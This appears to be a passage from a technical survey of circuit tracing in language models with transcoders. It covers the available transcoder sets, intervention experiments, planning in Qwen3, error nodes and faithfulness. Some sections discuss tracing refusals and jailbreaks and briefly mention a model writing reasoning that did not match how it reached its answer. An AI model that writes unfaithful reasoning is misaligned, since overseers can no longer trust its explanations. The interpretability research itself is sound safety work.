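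Version 0.4.0 added custom attribution targets, which let users trace something other than the most likely next tokens. Version 0.5.0 added TopK transcoders. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, credit this addition to Hanna and Zheng Zhao, whose group at Meta had trained transcoders of this type. Their April 2026 post also introduced Neuronpedia's graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3 1.7B.

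### The available transcoders

The library does not train transcoders, so a researcher can trace a model only if someone has already trained a set of transcoders for it. The sets differ in the activation function that decides which features are active. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps every positive value, however small. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and sets values below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 0.8 stays 0.8.

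The table lists the main sets for small models. The counts are rounded, with "k" for thousand and "M" for million.

| Model | Type | Activation | Features | Trained by | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | JumpReLU | 16k per layer | Google DeepMind | Base |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer (two sets) | ReLU | 426k and 2.5M in total | Hanna and Piotrowski | Base |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer | ReLU | Not listed | Hanna and Piotrowski | Base |
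| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | ReLU | 524k in total | Hanna and Piotrowski | Base |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Per-layer | ReLU | 164k per layer for the 4B model | Hanna and Piotrowski | Instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Cross-layer | Not listed | 20k per layer, 573k in total | BluelightAI | Base |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Per-layer, with and without a skip path | JumpReLU | 16k or 256k per layer | Google DeepMind | Both |
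| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Cross-layer, with and without a skip path | JumpReLU | 256k or 512k | Google DeepMind | Both |

Some transcoder sets are listed by features per layer and others by total features, so their sizes are easy to misjudge. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists the larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B at 98,000 features per layer. Across 26 layers, that comes to the total of 2.5 million. The smaller CLT has about 16,000 features per layer, the same as Google's per-layer set. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page lists 164,000 features for each layer of that model.

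The Qwen3 family has CLTs only for its two smallest base models. The company BluelightAI published them in December 2025 as *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*. According to its product page, the company trained them on about 750 million tokens, and they work with *circuit-tracer*. The page gives no figure for how much error the transcoders leave.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the largest collection, for Gemma 3, on 19 December. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) aimed for an average of either 10 or 100 active features per token in each layer, so a graph made with one set of transcoders can contain ten times as many feature nodes as a graph made with another. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. To save compute, they started each CLT from features of the per-layer transcoders and skipped any feature that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier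 layer.

The last column of the table is the most important for research on refusals. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have transcoders made for instruction-tuned models, which can refuse a request. McDougall and colleagues made the Gemma 3 transcoders by further training the base model's transcoders on conversations, with user prompts from two public chat collections and replies written by the Gemma models. Since both versions start from the same features, a researcher can compare a feature before and after the model learned to follow instructions. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have no such pair in the library, so anyone tracing their chat versions has to use the base model's transcoders.

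The library's documentation also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model larger than most models studied so far. EleutherAI has published a skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with a width of 131,000 features, according to its name. It has no model card to explain how it was made, so it is a poor choice for work that others should be able to check.

### From a prompt to a tested circuit

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the tools together on the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues had given Claude 3.5 Haiku. They loaded Gemma 2 2B with the CLT with 2.5 million features and drew the graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They then labeled the important features by hand, after reading the examples that activated each one most. As in the Claude graph, features for Texas appeared between "Dallas" and "Austin".

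An annotated graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia, which appears to use Google's per-layer transcoders, shows an example of this labeling. It has 19 features in five groups. Six features at the word "Dallas", in layers from 4 to 20, form the "Texas" group. Five features at the word "capital" form another. A third group has four features at the final word, "is", that promote the names of capital cities. The other two groups cover the word "state" and prepositions that come before place names.

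To test whether the Texas features determine the answer, the researchers needed features for a different state. They drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they made two changes at once:

- They multiplied the activations of the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4.
- They set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the Oakland prompt.

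They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. The model's most likely next tokens before and after were:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in top five | 0.303 |
| San | Not in top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | Not in top five |
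| Fort | 0.036 | Not in top five |

In the published chart of these probabilities, the prompt is "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". A replication should test both wordings, because a small change in the prompt can shift the probabilities.

The result supports the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as the same swap did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The change was also fairly specific, since the probability of "not", which continues the sentence without naming a city, stayed exactly the same.

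The settings were extreme, however. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. For example, a Texas feature with an activation of 5 goes to −20. Even then, "Austin" kept a probability of almost 9%. Like Anthropic's interventions, the experiment does not measure how much of the original 44% came through the features. Constrained patching up to layer 21 also leaves only the MLPs in the last four layers free to respond.

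Lin repeated the test on Neuronpedia, suppressing the two steps of the reasoning separately. When he suppressed the "capital" group, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group without replacing it, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one, as one would expect from the graph. Lin calls this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

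The library can keep an intervention active while the model writes, which is useful because many misbehaviors take more than one token to show. In their second case study, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". The researchers then set the features for Spanish text to −2 times their original value at every position except the opening marker, and kept them there as the model generated each new token. The continuation became "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the sport stayed the same, which suggests that the model handles the two separately.

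### Memory, prompt length and labeling

A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. To fit both on one graphics processor, the library keeps the transcoders' decoder matrices on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB of graphics memory for models larger than Gemma 2 2B. Only Gemma 2 2B fits in Google's free Colab service.

A study of many prompts needs more computing resources than tracing a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space for their experiments on the Qwen3 family. The experiments can run on a processor with 40 GB of memory, but one with about 140 GB finishes them in roughly a day. Most university groups can meet these requirements, though a home computer can't.

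Long prompts require even more computation and memory. The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the table of edges has a row and a column for each node, so doubling the length of a prompt makes the full table about four times as large. The limit of 7,500 traced features keeps the work manageable. With the default batch size of 256, tracing that many features takes about 30 batches of backward passes.

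When Neuronpedia introduced graphs for Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, and did not yet allow interventions on that model. Lin expected to raise the limit soon, but in the meantime it was too short for many jailbreaks, which surround a request with a long story or a set of instructions. Researchers who wanted to trace these had to install the library on their own machines, where memory limits prompt length.

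Computing a graph is often the smaller part of the work, because a person still has to label and group the features. Hanna and colleagues call this "highly manual", and *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, a post about BluelightAI's transcoders, makes the same complaint. Neuronpedia offers labels written by a language model, but they need checking. One older label was "citation numbers" for a feature that promotes the digit 8 as the next token.

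The labor limits what researchers can conclude. Most published circuits explain one prompt or a few, so a circuit for one jailbreak may do little to explain another. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many attribution graphs into an account of a whole task.

### Tracing the choice between refusing and complying

By default, the library traces only the tokens that make up 95% of the probability. This suits a question with one right answer, but in a jailbreak it can omit the most interesting alternative, the refusal. If a model answers a harmful request and gives "Sure" a 97% probability as the first token, the default graph has a single logit node, for "Sure". The graph shows what supported the compliant answer but has no node for a refusal.

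A custom target solves this problem. The researcher picks one token that usually begins a refusal, such as "I" in "I can't help with that", and one that begins a compliant answer, and traces the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Sure}) - \text{logit}(\text{I}) = \log \frac{p(\text{Sure})}{p(\text{I})}$$

The second equality follows from the way a model converts logits into probabilities. A difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means that "Sure" is about 7.4 times as likely as "I". Because the frozen model is linear, the edge from a node $s$ to this target is simply

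$$E_{s \to \Delta} = E_{s \to \text{Sure}} - E_{s \to \text{I}}$$

A feature that marks the start of a reply might add 2.0 to both logits. It favors neither answer, so its edge to the difference is 0 and it is correctly excluded from the direct causes. A feature for dangerous requests might add 1.5 to "I" and subtract 0.5 from "Sure". Its edge is −2.0, and the negative sign means it pushed toward refusal. In a graph for "Sure" alone, the same feature would have an edge of only −0.5 and might look unimportant.

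But the two tokens are an imperfect proxy for whether the model refuses. "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", and a model may start with a friendly word and refuse in the next sentence. A researcher should first sample full replies to check that the chosen tokens separate refusals from compliance.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a target that does not depend on particular words. A user can trace any direction in the model's internal activity, so the target could be a direction that stands for refusal itself. One way to find it is to record the model's activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers, and subtract the second average from the first:

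$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answered}}$$

The backward pass then starts from $v$ instead of a token's vector, and the graph shows which features moved the model toward or away from refusing. If the refused prompts in the sample were also longer or ruder than the others, $v$ will partly represent length or rudeness. The researcher therefore has to change the activity along $v$ and confirm that this changes whether the model refuses.

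Hanna and Ameisen note that few researchers had traced such directions. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied refusals or jailbreaks systematically with feature circuits, even though Anthropic's case studies had covered both.

### Planning in the Qwen3 family

The released transcoders also let researchers test whether a mechanism found in a large model exists in smaller ones. Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that fit it, which they call backward planning.

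Their simplest task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model has not yet written. In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

All five models did well when the right article was "a", but this is the more common article and a model can get it right by habit. The results for "an" separated the sizes:

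| Qwen3 model | Choice of "an" when correct | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always chose "a" instead | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Improved steadily with size | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
| 14B | Correct in over 80% of cases | Many active on successes and failures alike |

The smaller models could fail even when they had the answer. On a related task about counting dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but did not use that number to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

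For this comparison, Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to identify planning features instead of labeling thousands of features by hand. A planning feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt. It also had to promote the planned word or the beginning of it, or have that word in at least half of its ten strongest examples. The rule selected much the same features as a manual search.

They then tested these features by changing their values. When a model correctly chose "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by 5 made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features by 5 did not improve the answers, so the gain did not come from disturbing the model in general.

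The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly or through other features. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt the answers as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". This agrees with the graphs, although the planning features carried only a small share of the total influence in them.

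The mid-sized models thus seem to have a working mechanism that often fails to start. A researcher who looked only at their errors might conclude that they had no planning features. A feature can also be missing from a graph because the transcoder failed to learn it, which weakens the comparison across sizes. But the two smallest models also lacked the behavior, which makes it more likely that they really lack the features.

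The results for rhyming verse were less encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", activated features for "rabbit" before writing the next line, then wrote the line to end on that word. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 opening lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its graphs showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model found the sound it needed to rhyme.

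To test for planning directly, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated features for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the features controlled the final word. They then removed the last word from the new line and from the original line, and asked the model to finish each with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both. The new line was therefore no better suited to the new rhyme than the original line, so the second condition for planning was not met.

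A few graphs of the 14B model contained features for a particular upcoming word, usually in short phrases such as "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models wrote a whole phrase that suited the word in a minority of cases. The effect depended on how strongly the researchers activated the features.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a model learns to plan first in common and useful cases, such as choosing an article, and may never learn to plan in rarer ones. They found no single planning mechanism that served every task.

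These results limit what researchers can learn about misbehavior in large models from small ones. A circuit in Gemma 2 2B may well have a counterpart in a larger model, and the Dallas circuit does resemble the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The absence of a circuit in a small model is much weaker evidence about a larger one. If a small model's graph shows no sign of planning, a model many times larger may still plan, and the rhyming experiments showed such a difference.

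Anthropic traced cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote reasoning that did not match how it had reached its answer. Hanna and Ameisen could not study this in Qwen3 because the models with transcoders struggled with tasks that complex. They attributed the problem to a shortage of open transcoders for more capable models. The Gemma 3 release, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, has eased that shortage, but almost all published tracing of misbehavior still uses much smaller models.

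## August 2025 to January 2026: how much the error nodes leave unexplained

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) is a joint study by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. By then, Neuronpedia users had drawn more than 7,000 attribution graphs, and several groups had written their own code for the method. The graphs generally made sense, but some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret others. In many cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuit.

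The researchers did not count these cases, but they measured how much different types of transcoder leave to error nodes. This is useful because most small models have transcoders of only one or two types.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2

The team trained several types of transcoder on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens for each. They gave each type roughly the same number of parameters to keep the comparison fair. The per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had about 131,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had only about 33,000, because each CLT feature has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to.

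They then drew unpruned graphs for 260 chosen prompts and calculated replacement scores, which measure how much of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens. They plotted these scores against L0, the average number of features active per token. GPT-2's vector for the first token of a text is unusually large and distorts the scores, so they put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and excluded the marker from the attribution.

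CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token. The researchers describe the PLTs as worse, but not dramatically so. The gap was wider in Anthropic's "telephone" example, but that example covered only one prompt, and the CLT had far more parameters because both types had 10 million features. The example also used an 18-layer model, and PLT paths can get longer in deeper models. The GPT-2 result may therefore understate the gap for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

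The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU worked best for CLTs, while JumpReLU and TopK did about equally well for PLTs.

The advantage of CLTs is a problem for research on refusals, because most transcoders for small instruction-tuned models are per-layer.

The team also tried a design with fewer decoders, called an incremental CLT. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder at every layer, and its activity at layer 5 is the sum of its encoders' outputs at layers 1 to 5. A 12-layer model needs 12 sets of decoders, compared with 78 for an ordinary CLT. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of the same size. With a linear skip path added, they roughly matched ordinary CLTs, and the team was still investigating why.

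### Why skip paths lower reconstruction error but not the share of error

Paulo and colleagues had shown that the linear path in a skip transcoder lowers reconstruction error, but they had not tested it in circuits. The linear path might also improve the graphs. If a feature at layer 3 writes a direction into the residual stream, the linear paths at layers 4, 5 and beyond carry that direction into their own outputs. The feature then affects several layers, as a CLT feature does, but skip transcoders need much less compute.

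On GPT-2, the skip path lowered reconstruction error. However, skip transcoders generally had lower replacement scores than the same transcoders without the path, except when very few features were active.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the skip path supplies 5 units of an MLP's output, and 40% of the skip path's input comes from earlier error nodes. All 5 units count as reconstructed, but in the graph only 3 lead back to features and tokens, and the other 2 lead back to earlier errors. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip paths pass errors from layer to layer in this way and increase their effect on the output.

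The results for Llama 3.2 1B were mostly similar. CLTs again beat PLTs, and the activation functions performed about equally well. Skip transcoders again had lower replacement scores at the same reconstruction error, but they reduced that error enough to outperform plain PLTs overall, though not CLTs. A skip transcoder is therefore a reasonable choice for Llama 3.2 1B when no CLT is available, but it may not help with another model.

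The researchers also tested whether better predictions would produce better graphs. They fine-tuned GPT-2's skip transcoders to bring the predictions of the full replacement model, with every MLP replaced and no error terms, closer to those of the original model. The table shows the results. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical.

| Measure | Before | After |
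|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance in MLP outputs left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.230 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions moved much closer to the original model's, but the share of influence that leads back to tokens fell slightly. The researchers did not pursue the idea further, although they thought a different balance between the two training aims might work better.

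*CLT-Forge* reports that training directly for a high replacement score made the results unstable and noisy, so its library trains for low reconstruction error instead. Lower reconstruction error usually means a higher replacement score among transcoders of the same type, but this relationship doesn't hold between types, as the skip transcoders show.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses reconstruction error and the replacement score to measure how well the transcoders copy the MLPs, and KL divergence and agreement on the most likely token to judge the replacement model as a whole. Transcoders for Gemma 3 do worse on KL divergence than comparable ones for Llama and Qwen. The paper links this to an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

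### Published scores for the small open models

Few researchers have published scores for the transcoders that most open case studies use. The table lists the scores found for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3, with two GPT-2 entries for comparison.

| Model | Transcoders | Replacement score | Completeness score | Prompts | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | Not found | Not found | – | – |
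| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | Not found for full graphs | Not found for full graphs | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer, skip and cross-layer, from the joint study | Chart only | Not found | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer, from *CLT-Forge* | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer, from Hanna and Piotrowski | Not found | Not found | – | – |
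| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | Not found | Not found | – | – |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 1.7B | Cross-layer | Not found | Not found | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | Per-layer with skip path, from the joint study | 0.723 | Not found | Presumably the 260 chosen prompts | Presumably none |
| GPT-2 small | Cross-layer, from *CLT-Forge* | 0.77 | Not stated | One: "The opposite of "large" is" | Not stated |

A score marked "Not found" may still exist. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* covers Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the replacement score is one of its measures.

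*CLT-Forge* provides the only numbers in the table for any of the three model families. Its team trained a Llama transcoder with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or just over a million in total. To check that the library matches earlier work, *CLT-Forge* reports one set of approximate figures for both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The explained variance is about 0.7 to 0.8, so the transcoders miss 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs. On these figures, about a fifth of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

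The post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses Neuronpedia's graph metrics to check its results on Gemma 2 2B. Its scores are for grouped graphs, so they can't be used as scores for full graphs. The prompts were short and factual, and the post expresses low confidence that the approach would work on adversarial prompts.

None of the numbers in the table comes from a jailbreak. Transcoders tend to do worse on text unlike their training data, such as the scrambled malware request that Ameisen and colleagues traced. A jailbreak in unusual wording would therefore probably score lower than 0.8, even if ordinary sentences score that high. Anyone tracing a jailbreak should calculate the scores for that graph and publish them with the circuit.

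### The January 2026 correction

Some graphs made before 2026 also contain more error than they should. On 14 January 2026, Hanna and colleagues released version 0.3.1 of *circuit-tracer*, which corrected the error nodes for skip transcoders. For a skip transcoder, the correct error term is

$$e = y - (W_2z + W_{skip}x + b_2)$$

Here $W_2z$ is the contribution of the features, $W_{skip}x$ is the contribution of the skip path and $b_2$ is a constant. Earlier versions left out the skip path when they calculated the error, which gave

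$$e_{old} = y - (W_2z + b_2) = e + W_{skip}x$$

So the old error node included the skip path's entire contribution. For example, if an MLP's output is 10, with 4 from the features and 5 from the skip path, the true error is 1, but the old code would have given 6.

This mistake also affected the rest of the graph. Suppose a feature receives 9 units from other features and tokens and 1 unit from an error node, so the error node supplies 10% of its input. If the error node is six times too large, its share rises to 40% and every other node's share falls. The replacement and completeness scores would be too low. The ranking of nodes could also change, and pruning could remove features that belonged in the graph.

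The mistake affects graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with skip transcoders in earlier versions of the library, though the library had supported Gemma 3 for at most two weeks. Graphs of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 are not affected, because their transcoders have no skip path. The same release corrected the error nodes for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models.

Anyone relying on an older Llama graph should check which transcoders it used and redraw it if those transcoders had a skip path. Intervention results are more reliable because they measure the real model's output, but a researcher may have tested the wrong features if the graph ranked them incorrectly.

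If the joint study's scores came from the affected code, its results for skip transcoders would need checking too. Their true scores would be higher than reported, and skip paths might help more than the study suggests. The study's comparison of plain PLTs with plain CLTs would not change.

### Layer, sparsity, pruning and prompt length

Even with correct code, the share of error varies greatly from graph to graph, partly because some layers are harder to imitate than others. In the joint study, the researchers recommend monitoring each layer separately during training because layers can behave very differently. In Google DeepMind's CLT experiments, the number of active features generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. An average over all layers can therefore hide a layer that the transcoder imitates badly.

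The effect of an error also depends on which nodes it feeds. Suppose an error node supplies 30% of the input to a refusal feature whose influence on the output is 0.5. The error contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 through that feature. If the feature's influence were 0.02, the error would contribute only 0.006. Two graphs with equally large reconstruction errors can therefore have very different replacement scores.

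At every layer, a transcoder that uses more features at once usually leaves less error. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Hanna and colleagues' documentation for *circuit-tracer*, an early version's preset for Gemma 2 2B loaded the sparsest of Google's transcoders at each layer. This keeps graphs small but probably leaves more error than denser transcoders would.

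An analyst can also get a small graph by pruning a larger one. The joint study compared the two approaches by pruning graphs from transcoders of varying sparsity. For a given final size, combining sparsity with pruning gave the best replacement scores. The researchers estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the analyst wants after pruning. An analyst who wants 10 features per token would therefore choose a transcoder with 50 to 100 active features per token.

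For Gemma 3, following this advice means choosing Google's sets with about 100 active features per token over those with about 10. But the estimate comes from GPT-2, and the best ratio may differ in other models.

Scores after pruning also depend on how the code counts the nodes it removes. In the joint study, Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. If an error node contributes 3 to some target and two removed features contribute 2 and −2, the new error node still contributes 3. A program that treated the removed features as separate errors would count 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and give the same pruned graph a lower score.

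Prompt length is the least understood of these influences. Doubling a prompt's length doubles the number of error nodes, but it also adds tokens and features, so the error nodes' share of the influence doesn't necessarily rise. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that scores rose with length in the conversations it examined. Lindsey and colleagues list long prompts as an open problem and ask whether a few token positions would dominate such graphs. Long jailbreaks would be useful to study because the words that change the model's behavior may be far from the request.

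### How errors add up along a path

The replacement score falls with path length because errors compound. If every step on a path of $n$ steps keeps a share $c$ of the influence, the part that reaches the prompt is roughly

$$R \approx c^{\,n}$$

Anthropic's published figures fit this formula surprisingly well. For the "telephone" prompt, the completeness scores were 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs. On another prompt, the average paths were 2.3 and 3.7 steps long. The formula gives

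$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

The actual replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The close match is partly luck, because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts, but it supports the idea that longer paths account for most of the gap.

By the same formula, a CLT with paths of 2.3 steps must explain about 91% of the input at each step to reach a replacement score of 0.8, and PLTs with paths of 3.7 steps must explain about 94%. Small improvements in reconstruction can therefore matter a good deal for deep models, where paths may be even longer.

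Long paths also risk what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If one layer's transcoder has failed to learn its feature in a chain of similar PLT features, the chain stops there and the analyst can't trace it further back. A CLT avoids this when one feature replaces the whole chain.

### When features give the right output by a different computation

A low share of error shows that the features account for most of the output, but not that they compute it the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function that fails on other inputs. They call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the model.

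Anthropic researchers took up this problem in a July 2025 note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They built a toy problem in which a transcoder must imitate a model that computes absolute values, with some of the data repeated. An example with made-up numbers shows why repetition can lead a transcoder astray. Suppose the model receives lists of three numbers and turns each number positive. It can do this with one unit for positive values and one for negative values at each place in the list, since

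$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A faithful transcoder would do the same and have three active features on a typical list. But if the list (3, −2, 4) appears very often in the training data, the transcoder can learn a single feature that recognizes this list and writes (3, 2, 4). The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it needs one active feature instead of three. Reconstruction is perfect, so the error node is zero, but the graph shows a memorized answer even though the model calculated it.

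The note also explains that this problem is limited because a transcoder has to match the model's internal state after each layer, with only one nonlinear step to do it. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. The toy problem shows that transcoders can diverge from the model despite this constraint, but it doesn't show how often they do so in real models.

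Addition is the best-studied case in language models. Other researchers, including Kantamneni and Tegmark, found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix. Position along the helix's axis gives a number's size, and the angle around the axis gives a repeating property such as the last digit. A model could add numbers by rotating around the helix. The attribution graphs for addition contain lookup features, such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they show no helix.

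In the joint study, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure like this. Training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not the arrangement of points in space. A smooth curve can become a list of separate cases, just as a table of sines gives correct values without showing that they lie on a wave.

The two accounts of addition may be partly compatible. Ameisen and colleagues regard the features for last digits and rough size as high- and low-precision versions of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. They also found important features that do not fit the helix, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, so the helix account also seems incomplete. The graphs may describe addition correctly but in fragments.

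A similar comparison in GPT-2 uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model has to continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) traced the prompt with a CLT of about 590,000 features, then tested the most influential features on about 100 starting years.

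Some features promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. One of them raised the probability of 62 even when the war had begun in 1790. Another feature was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. The researchers also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

Together, these features can produce sensible answers, but they do not look like the general comparison that the neurons seemed to perform. Goodfire suggests that one reason may be the method, which measures each feature's effect in isolation even though many features act at once in the model. The joint study attributes the narrow features to the way sparse transcoders learn, and suggests that drawing graphs for many starting years might recover the general rule.

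The same doubt applies to rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the correct ending. The graph looks much the same whether the model really combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one good rule into several poor ones.

### A particular risk with cross-layer transcoders

CLTs can also be unfaithful because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies this in a small model that computes true-or-false statements by a known mechanism. The CLT replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits, though its output still matched the model's.

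For example, a model might work out at layer 1 whether A and B are both true, then combine the result with C at layer 2. A CLT feature at layer 1 could respond to A, B and C together and write the final answer to layer 2, so the graph would have no node for the intermediate result. An earlier post on the same work reports that sparsity penalties encourage this, and gives preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs also disagree in real models.

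This weakens the case for CLTs somewhat. Their shorter paths lose less influence to error nodes, which raises their replacement scores. A CLT's score may also rise if it wrongly removes a step. A higher replacement score alone therefore doesn't show that a CLT graph is closer to the model than a PLT graph.

The graphs of Gemma 2 2B for the Dallas question contain a path through "Texas" and also shortcuts that lead straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model may have memorized a direct link between the two cities, but in a graph made with a CLT, a shortcut could also come from the transcoder. Redrawing the graph with PLTs would help to distinguish these explanations, because a PLT feature can't write to later layers. If the shortcut appears with both types of transcoder, it probably comes from the model.

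Larger transcoders do not necessarily solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues compared interventions in the local replacement model and the original model, and found a normalized squared error of about 0.4 after one layer. Larger cross-layer transcoders had lower reconstruction error but predicted the size of effects less accurately, so a lower share of error can come with worse predictions.

### What a partial graph is good for

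Many supporters of attribution graphs accept these limits and use the graphs to generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to cataloging finch beaks, which gave biologists observations to explain before they had a theory of evolution. On this view, a graph with many error nodes can still be valuable if it suggests a mechanism researchers would not have guessed, because they can then test it in the real model.

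The joint study describes one such case in Llama 3.2 1B. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with ", he was arrested", which makes the file the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", which makes it the subject of the next clause. The researchers used transcoder circuits to identify features that mark the end of a clause and features that mark a word as the subject. When they changed the values of these features, the model continued the fragment differently. This is evidence that the features help the model choose a reading, whatever share of the graph consists of error nodes.

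Such a test covers only the features that appear in the graph. Suppose 40% of the influence on a harmful answer starts at error nodes, and suppressing a group of features makes the model refuse. The experiment shows that those features matter on this prompt, but it does not rule out a second mechanism inside the error nodes that might produce the same harmful answer on another prompt. A safety researcher who wants to fix the cause of a jailbreak needs to know about both mechanisms.

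The error nodes may well contain something important. A discussion of *What is the functional role of SAE errors* considers the possibility that sparse autoencoders leave out structures in the model's activity that are small but spread over several dimensions. An autoencoder would need several features to represent such a structure, and those features would improve reconstruction only slightly, so training does little to favor them. If the same is true of transcoders, a small reconstruction error could still include a mechanism with a large effect on behavior. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat error nodes as random noise.

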